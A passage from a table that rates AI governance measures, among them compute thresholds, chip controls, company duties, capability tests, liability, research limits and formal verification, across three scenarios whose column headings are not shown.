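| Compute thresholds | Useful first filter | Cover the network but miss the added software | Almost no use |
| Chip controls and data-centre monitoring | Strong | Fairly strong | May limit the number of copies |
| Duties on companies | Strong | Strong, except for small firms using rented models | Cover a big company's discovery but not a small group's |
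| Capability tests | Useful, but getting harder | Useful if testers try the whole system | Need to measure learning speed, and somebody has to submit the system |
| Incident reporting | Useful | Useful | Useful only if small accidents come first |
| Liability | Works on rich companies | Works, though blame is harder to divide | Weak without compulsory insurance |
| Limits on research | Less needed if chip controls hold | Hard to enforce | The most direct brake, and very hard to enforce |
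| Perplexity limits | Partial, since they miss reinforcement learning | Partial, since they also miss symbolic parts | Probably no effect |
| Formal verification | Works for exact rules about outputs | Works for exact rules and some internal steps | Works for exact rules, if the developer allows checks |
| Resilience | Useful | Useful | Useful, and perhaps the main defence left |
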